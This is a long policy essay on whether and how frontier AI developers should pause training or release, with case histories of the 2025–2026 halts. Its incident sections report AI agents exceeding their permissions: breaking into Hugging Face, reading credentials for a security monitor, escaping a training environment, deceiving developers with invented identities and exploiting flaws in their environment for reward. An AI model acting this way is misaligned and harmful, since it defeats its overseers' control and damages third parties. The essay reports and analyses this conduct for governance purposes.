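| Situation | What Anthropic undertook to do |
|---|---|
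| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay its own highly capable models until it can |
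| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead fits the race model well, because it would use its lead to work on safety for as long as the lead lasted. But it would need clear evidence about competitors who keep their best models private. Its promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so one careless competitor would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic made no promise to halt in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation people worry about most.

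Under a procedure Anthropic set for itself, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if the company decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models pose the risk anyway. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to press for regulation. Anthropic also committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

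### Was it ever a promise?

Critics of the change argue that a promise dropped under pressure was never a real commitment. A promise to halt is useful only when halting would hurt the developer, and competition was the most obvious reason it would. Anthropic could foresee that in 2023. Anyone who trusted the company more, or pressed less hard for regulation, because of the old policy had relied on a promise that Anthropic withdrew before it was needed. By Anthropic's own account, the company had not yet had to choose between keeping the promise and leaving the field to less careful developers.

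The company also had a stake in the question it was deciding. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that halting alone would help nobody.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company had always called the policy voluntary and open to change, and that it changed the policy openly, before reaching the levels where the old promise would have been hardest to keep. It could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. And if halting alone would make the world less safe, a company that halted anyway would be putting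 its reputation ahead of everyone else's safety.

The defenders have a good case on honesty but a weaker one on substance, because it depends on Anthropic's own forecast that things would go worse without the company. The change also made Anthropic harder to hold to account. Outsiders could object under the old policy that it had trained a model without the required safeguards, but now they would usually have to object that a written argument was unconvincing.

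Amodei has since made a broader, less formal commitment. He wrote in his November essay that he thinks AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is hard to reconcile with the February argument. If AI couldn't be built safely and Anthropic alone stopped, its development would be left to people who hadn't noticed the danger, which is the outcome Anthropic gave as its reason for not promising to pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

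### Harm that a rival would cause anyway

The argument about rivals is much stronger for some dangers than for others. The earlier rule was to halt when the expected harm, *p* × *H*, exceeds the cost of delay, *C*. To account for competition, let *r* be the share of that harm that would happen anyway because a rival offers something similar. Halting alone is then worthwhile when *p* × *H* × (1 − *r*) exceeds *C*.

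In the earlier example, a model that had set off an alarm had an expected harm of about $750 million, and delaying it cost $200 million. The developer should still halt unless rivals would cause more than about 73% of that harm anyway.

For help with weapons, *r* can be close to 1. Someone who wants to make a pathogen will use whichever model is available, so holding back a release achieves little once a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards. But *r* is much lower when the risk is that a company's own model might misbehave. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's test environment, and another company's agents wouldn't have carried out that attack in their place. Rivals' models add their own dangers to those from OpenAI's models.

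The distinction matters less for a disaster so large that it could happen only once, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. In that case, a company that halts training may only delay the disaster until a rival causes it. The delay still has some value if researchers use the time well. But if the halt also pushes the remaining companies into a closer race, *r* can rise above 1, and halting then does net harm.

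People who think halts are harmful point to the benefits that halts would delay. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. This is a serious objection to stopping the whole field, but it has less force when only one company stops. Rivals who would supply the dangerous abilities anyway would mostly supply the medical advances too, so the public would lose little and most of the loss would fall on the company.

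### Leading by example

A halt might also help by changing what other companies do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes how it can work through hiring. When recruits tell him that they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

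There is some evidence that developers follow each other's example. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later used filters against biological weapons much like Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring developers to publish such policies. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its example spread, but the order of events is not in dispute.

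Rivals, though, mostly copied documents and filters, which are easy to adopt compared with a halt. Events in August 2026 were a small test of whether a halt would spread in the same way. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra on 7 August. A week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. The two companies had different models and different test results, so Anthropic may have been right. But OpenAI's example did not lead it to halt at once. Anthropic's own delay in training came more than three months later, after much else had happened.

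Amodei concedes that a developer sets an example most effectively when it leads the field, and that leading speeds up the whole field. A leader that halts long enough to fall behind therefore loses some of the influence that made its halt worthwhile. This favours short halts for a stated purpose.

Halting a project can also make a company's warning more believable, because the company is giving up revenue over a test result. Critics have accused Anthropic of hype when it talks about the dangers of its own products, and warnings alone are hard to tell apart from advertising. A halt only adds credibility if the company publishes what it found, since an unexplained delay looks much like ordinary technical trouble.

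The political effect is harder to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for other developers to agree. Amodei noted in November that a White House accord had since advocated similar steps across the industry. Officials may have been following Anthropic's lead, or they and Anthropic may have been responding to the same events that summer. Voluntary restraint could also make regulation less likely, if it persuades legislators that the companies are managing the risks themselves.

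### Agreeing to stop together

If a lone halt often achieves too little, developers could agree to halt at the same time. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
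4. Developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

The notice to other developers sets this apart from an ordinary if-then commitment. A company that acts on an alarming finding in its own model no longer gives its rivals an advantage, so it has less reason to avoid looking for problems.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure makes it comply. In another, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In a third, they hire a single auditor to test everyone's models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

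False alarms do more harm under a joint scheme, because one failed test affects the whole industry. If five developers each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a round of testing, there is a 41% chance of at least one. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, and Bostrom and colleagues noted this reverse form, in which any member of a group can spoil something worthwhile. The tests discussed earlier are probably not accurate enough to justify stopping five companies automatically. An auditor could retest the model before the other developers had to act, or the scheme could cover only the kind of work that produced the result.

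A single company can also easily spoil a joint scheme by refusing to join. If each of the five companies independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a pause isn't needed, the pause will be incomplete 41% of the time.

### Competition law

Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a particular obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output much like price-fixing, and usually condemn it without asking whether it did any good. An agreement among several AI companies to hold back their best models could look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

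Good intentions may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that defendants can't justify an agreement under the Sherman Act by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress can make exceptions.

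The rule is sensible because an agreement to slow a technology can easily serve the companies at the public's expense. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. Leading AI developers could similarly use a joint pause to save money on training, or to protect their position against newcomers, while describing it as a safety measure.

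The legal risk of coordinated pausing depends on how companies coordinate. Companies that watch one another and each decide independently to pause are generally on safe legal ground. An explicit agreement to pause carries the most risk. Using an independent auditor reduces how much competitors need to tell each other, but a promise to pause whenever the auditor finds a problem is still an agreement. A law requiring companies to pause would largely remove the risk.

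Companies may be able to coordinate without a new law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and under the Defense Production Act the government can sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence against competition claims. European law can exempt agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, although a pause would not fit that description well. All of these options depend on officials, as does Amodei's plan for pacing. He described some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies as "legally challenging" and in need of government support.

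### Promises that depend on others

A company can also promise to halt if its competitors do. Such promises are little use if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios described the situation, because each company would do best by racing whatever the others did, and so would break its promise. But a company might prefer a joint halt to racing ahead while others halt. It would then only need to be confident enough that the others would halt too.

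Suppose two companies each value a joint halt at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and halting alone at 0. If a company thinks the other will halt with probability *q*, halting is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so halting is better when *q* is above two-thirds. With five companies, where a halt works only if all of them join, each would have to be about 90% confident that any given one of the others will halt.

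If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, no amount of confidence would be enough to justify stopping, so penalties would be necessary. In the original example, better verification might be enough because it raises *q*.

Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for the others. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if they are already being careful, and if every company adopted the same wording, none would have to act. Avoiding this requires one company to go first or all of them to start on an agreed date.

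The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier (2026)* is the strongest sign that many insiders would welcome a joint slowdown. It had 1,134 signers when it came out on 28 July, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signers passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

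The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to halt or slow down.

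In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argued that the two sides were closer than they sounded, since most signers want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do. He quoted Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to it.

Signing required very little of these employees and committed neither them nor their employers to anything. But the statement may still have helped. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because it would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Each company now knows that many people at its rivals are worried too, and knows that its rivals know it. That should raise *q* a little. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

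### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI has also called for other developers to share standards on when development should slow or stop.

The company went further on 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in training. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. As Constantin (2026) described the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing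 each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from being left behind, and wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores.

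Perplexity has some advantages as a shared measure. It is a single number that developers can track during pretraining, before a model can do much, and it doesn't saturate as easily as an exam. But companies would have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also misses much of what a model learns in post-training, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in hacking ability. It is also unclear how to convert the score into a distance from human ability, because language models could already predict the next word better than people by 2022. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would need a separate test.

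Published scores would also show each company how far ahead or behind it is. In the race model, knowledge of this kind is dangerous compared with complete ignorance. But companies already know their own scores and lack only their rivals', and for them the table above is more encouraging. When two teams with enmity of 0.5 go from knowing only their own capability to knowing both, the chance of disaster falls from 56% to 42%. (The effect can reverse if skill matters much more than cutting corners.)

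OpenAI did not propose what the first limit should be, who should check that laboratories respect it, or what the penalty should be for exceeding it. Companies that agreed to such a limit among themselves would be agreeing to restrict what they make, so they would probably need a government's approval first.

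## What have developers done when warning signs appeared?

By the time OpenAI proposed shared limits, it and Anthropic had each stopped some of their own work more than once in five months, without waiting for any agreement. Knowing what the companies had said they would do helps in judging those halts.

### Promises on paper

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each policy a percentage score on every criterion and supported the scores with quotations. Under their ideal policy on halting, a company would firmly commit to pause development or deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place, and not to resume until it could. On their promises to halt development, four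 policies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less.

That looks harsher than METR's count, in which eight of twelve policies set conditions for halting development. The difference is probably due to the wording. Most of the policies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. A company can therefore set a condition for halting and still be free to continue when it is met.

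The policies scored poorly overall, though, not just on halting. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%. The scores also measure written policies, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. Several companies have since changed their policies. Two months after the study, for example, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

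### Adding safeguards instead of stopping

In 2025, developers whose models reached a threshold mostly did extra work before launch. Anthropic, for example, added its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May. It didn't announce a halt to training, internal use or release, and it decided for itself that the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI did the same. It strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. An if-then commitment should work this way, so these cases don't count against the developers. But they are poor evidence of what a company would do if its safeguards were not ready.

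In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had done this with a new model before. The public waited about two months, until Anthropic released a safer version in June. Staff and partners used the model throughout that time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until July 2026, neither company had publicly stopped a training run because of danger. OpenAI changed its mind because of an attack by its own agents, and it had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack.

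OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test in a closed environment. In late May, an internal team noticed one of them using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alarm about activity that staff traced to the same board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the people on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI must have interrupted its tests at some point, because CyberScoop reported that it resumed them on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face came after the tests resumed.

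Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in the week of 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack and that the company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI later established that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitor. Some of this happened on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure.

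No threshold would have prevented what happened. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, only as High, so the company's rules did not require full safeguards during development. The other model did most of the damage. It was a research system that only a few employees used, and OpenAI never meant to release it, so a rule about releases could not have applied to it.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It had not used those guardrails where the attack occurred. Its internal monitoring covered the work it considered most dangerous, but not every test in which a model could use tools. Training had probably made the problem worse, because agents in one run had sometimes earned high scores for exploiting flaws in their environment.

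After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could resume. Reinforcement learning on its latest models stopped for two weeks, and the largest run did not resume until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. To resume, a job needed wider monitoring and better isolation from the internet and other internal networks. OpenAI set these conditions and decided when it had met them.

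One of OpenAI's new rules addresses what went wrong in June. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the teams on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it, provided that the monitors had rated the message board as serious enough.

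### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example so far of a threshold leading to a halt. The company had published the definition of "Critical" in advance, and that definition led directly to OpenAI pausing some internal work on 7 August. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

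Work on Astra never stopped completely. By 18 August some of its training and testing met the new requirements and was going ahead, but engineers had yet to move many other jobs to safer systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). That was 27 days after the first announcement and two days after OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. The company's leadership had to be satisfied that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and OpenAI published some of the evidence. In a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, though other filters might have caught them.

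OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and placed decoys nearby that they could attack instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI still gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

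The delay cost OpenAI several weeks of sales of its most capable model, but the threshold wasn't the only cause. Fortune quoted an explanation that the release had slipped "because everything was paused", and the two-week stop after the Hugging Face attack had included some of Astra's training. Outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI would have delayed Astra if the threshold had been the only problem.

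Later evidence made the decision to release look less sound. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but on 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. The model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's tests and the institute's measured different things, so both results may be accurate. Still, OpenAI had relied on its own tests when it decided to end the halt, and a government laboratory found serious problems within a month.

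### Anthropic's quieter pause

Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer because of the three incidents in which Claude models had hacked real websites during tests. The incidents were disclosed in July, but hardly anyone outside the company knew about the stoppage until Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported it on 1 September.

Anthropic stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for unreleased models for several weeks while it worked to isolate the environments better and add real-time monitoring. Most of the training had resumed by September, but some environments still needed human review or better monitoring.

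The halt mainly took up staff time. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams stopped developing new features while this work went on. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their usual work. Those criteria were more definite than most conditions for ending a halt, although Anthropic wrote them and judged whether staff had met them.

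Anthropic had probably already paused some of its riskier training by mid-August, when it said that its most capable models did not need a pause. The pause and the statement are compatible because the statement was about the models' abilities and the pause was about where they trained. But anyone comparing the companies that month would have concluded that OpenAI had stopped and Anthropic had not, and a pause that nobody knows about can't encourage rivals to do the same.

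### A second stop at OpenAI, and a model that it shelved

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case they found keys to a Department of Education data service, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Hours later the company said it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

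TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also linked the pause to a more recent incident on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and the kill switch failed. OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run only 23 days earlier, after deciding that its new security was good enough. The escape may have involved a different system, but it suggests that OpenAI had been too optimistic about its repairs.

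OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. It gave no end date and did not say how it would judge its confidence. No government official had ordered the pause. Around the same time, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

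Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update due in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the limits of a task and one of reporting honestly what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

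OpenAI's decision to withhold a model meant for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, is probably the strongest evidence that a developer will give something up before any harm occurs. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some customers promised to switch to Anthropic. None of the three categories in OpenAI's framework covers dishonesty or overstepping, so the company could have released the model without breaking its published rules on dangerous capabilities.

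OpenAI's loss was limited, however, because it kept the base model, which had been expensive to pretrain, and planned to build later versions on it. A successor, GPT-6.2, followed that autumn. Because "the bar" was internal, outsiders couldn't tell how far GPT-6.1 had fallen short of it or whether OpenAI held the next version to the same standard.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Unlike the others, Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, was not prompted by an incident or test result. The company can extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work with no end date. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders,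 from the teams that build its models.

The same essay disclosed two other halts. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough for models that capable. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei described both delays as costly.

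Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had been on the stock market for eleven days and had just raised $81 billion, and its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. This could mean that the delay was too small to matter to the business, or that investors value a careful reputation. Either way, it weakens the common excuse that shareholders would never tolerate a halt. (One day's trading is thin evidence, and rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking were also circulating.)

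Outside pressure may have played a part, although Amodei called the decision proactive. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz found the record more mixed. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't see.

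### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers do not appear to have announced any comparable halt to training, though they had warnings too. After the Hugging Face attack, Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, and Johnson included Google among the companies whose models had escaped test environments that summer.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold that Google DeepMind had set for cyberattacks. According to the model's documentation, the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and it kept the model on the market. This was consistent with its policy, which calls for a plan after an alert but does not require a halt.

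xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has shown the least inclination to wait. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company deleted posts and temporarily switched off the chatbot's written replies there, then launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day.

These companies may have stopped work without saying so, as Anthropic did for much of the summer. But if they carried on, the developers that would gain most from a rival's pause are also the least likely to join it.

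### What the halts have in common

| Episode | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | Was a threshold set beforehand the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out help with biological weapons | Nothing, but the release had extra safeguards | No halt | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | General release | About two months, until a safer version | Apparently not |
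| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in by its own agents | Some testing and training | Two weeks for most reinforcement learning, longer for the largest run | No |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Some internal work, and release | 27 days until release | Yes |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Three break-ins during tests | Hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks, longer for some environments | No |
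| OpenAI, September 2026 | Escape from a training environment, and incidents on government sites | Training of its latest models | No end date given | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on two alignment tests | Release | For good, though the base model stayed in use | No, an unpublished standard |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Weak filters against misuse | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve | No, an unpublished standard |
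| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident; a wish for a higher standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No |

People who trust developers can find much in this record to support their view. In 2023 nobody knew whether any of these companies would ever stop a profitable project for safety reasons. Two leading developers have since done so repeatedly, though no law required it and they were competing with each other. They have lost weeks of sales, reassigned hundreds of staff and scrapped a finished product. OpenAI also published an unflattering account of its own mistakes, which is the only reason outsiders know about the alarm of 27 June.

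There is also some sign of improvement. The July halts followed break-ins at other companies. By late September OpenAI was willing to shelve a model because of test results alone, and in November Anthropic delayed a model before training it.

Sceptics can point out that thresholds set beforehand triggered only Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which did not halt any project, and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, which overlapped with a halt already under way. The companies improvised most of their other responses. Improvised halts can be sensible, but nobody can predict them, and a company that halts one project by choice can choose to continue another when money is short.

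The developer also decided each time when to end the halt. Most halts lasted between two weeks and two months, and the companies continued much of their other research meanwhile. A short halt may be appropriate when engineers know what to fix, such as a leaky test environment. None of these episodes tested whether a company would wait a year when it didn't know how to solve the problem.

The timing of the halts is more troubling than their length. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm in June and stopped training only after their agents had attacked another company. The damage was limited, which left time to learn from it. A habit of stopping after an incident protects people only if they can recover from the first serious one, and early-warning tests exist because recovery from some incidents may not be possible.

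Both sides depend on what the companies choose to disclose. There may have been other quiet halts like Anthropic's, which would make the record better than it looks. Staff have probably also dismissed alarms that nobody investigated afterwards because no break-in followed.

### How six weeks became two or three days

A halt can be costly to a company and still barely delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that Anthropic's training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

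The figure comes from a computer model of AI progress, in which AI increasingly speeds up the research that produces better AI. Forecasters can add a policy, such as a delay, to the model and see how much later a given ability arrives. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the model produces a wide range of possible delays, and the project reports the middle value.

The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying only one training run. Its researchers can keep using their existing models to look for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. They lose six weeks of the new model's help.

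A simplified calculation, much cruder than the project's model, shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only days. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the existing one. With it, researchers would have done 44.5 days' worth of work at the old speed during the 42-day delay. They are therefore 2.5 days' work behind, which takes about 2.4 days to make up once they have the new model. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the same delay would set them back by 21 days. They would lose the full six weeks only if research could not advance at all without the new model.

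Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research applies to every new frontier model, so it should have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, even though it looks like a smaller concession. Lifland estimated its effect on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. Both posts also cover the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

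| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Repeated waits delay research by less than their combined length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticized the offer and imagined six more generations of Claude before AI reached the most worrying levels. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days if research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock put the delay at less than half of that, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

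All these numbers depend on contested forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's forecasters all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no major slowdown. The most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasts that change this much in a few months are a weak basis for an estimate measured in days. Anthropic's delay will have a bigger effect if large training runs matter more, and automated research less, than the model assumes. But that effect could hardly exceed six weeks, and Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide "an extra year or two".

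Anthropic's defenders can fairly object that the delay shouldn't be judged by when dangerous capabilities arrive. The company delayed the run to improve its security and alignment, and 100 people working on those problems for six weeks do more than eleven person-years of work. If that work prevents a theft of the weights or reveals a flaw in how the next model behaves, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities. Whether it does either will depend on what those people find by January and whether Anthropic is willing to wait longer if they find too little.

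## Who should set the thresholds and judge whether they are crossed?

In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether six weeks of safety work have achieved enough for it to start training its next model. Many people would rather someone else made such decisions, which could mean giving someone else any of three separate jobs: choosing the threshold, running the tests, and declaring whether a model has crossed it.

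An AI developer usually sets the thresholds, tests its models and decides whether a threshold has been crossed, with some outside help on the tests. Drink-driving law gives these jobs to different bodies. Legislators choose the limit, police officers test drivers, and a court decides whether a driver was over it.

### Arguments for outsiders and for developers

The most obvious reason to involve outsiders is that they have no stake in the project. Their savings don't depend on the company's shares, and they have no earlier decisions to defend.

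Outsiders could also hold every company to the same standard. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is AI doubling the pace of progress. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If AI tripled the pace at both companies, Anthropic would be well past its threshold, but OpenAI would not have reached its threshold for speed. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would produce two and a half years' worth of progress, which is a lot to allow before the threshold is reached.

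An outside body could also stop a company from loosening its rules as a model approached a threshold. By May 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy seven times in less than three years. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic called the change minor and recorded it publicly, and the old standard may well have been too strict. But outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a rule because the rule was wrong or because the company was about to break it.

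Developers also have good arguments for making these decisions themselves. They know their models far better than anyone else, since they see every snapshot and use the models all day. They can also act quickly. OpenAI expects its teams to pause work after a serious security alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was false, and an outside committee could hardly meet in that time. Some of the evidence is also dangerous to share, because a full account of how a model helped someone plan a biological weapon would help others plan one.

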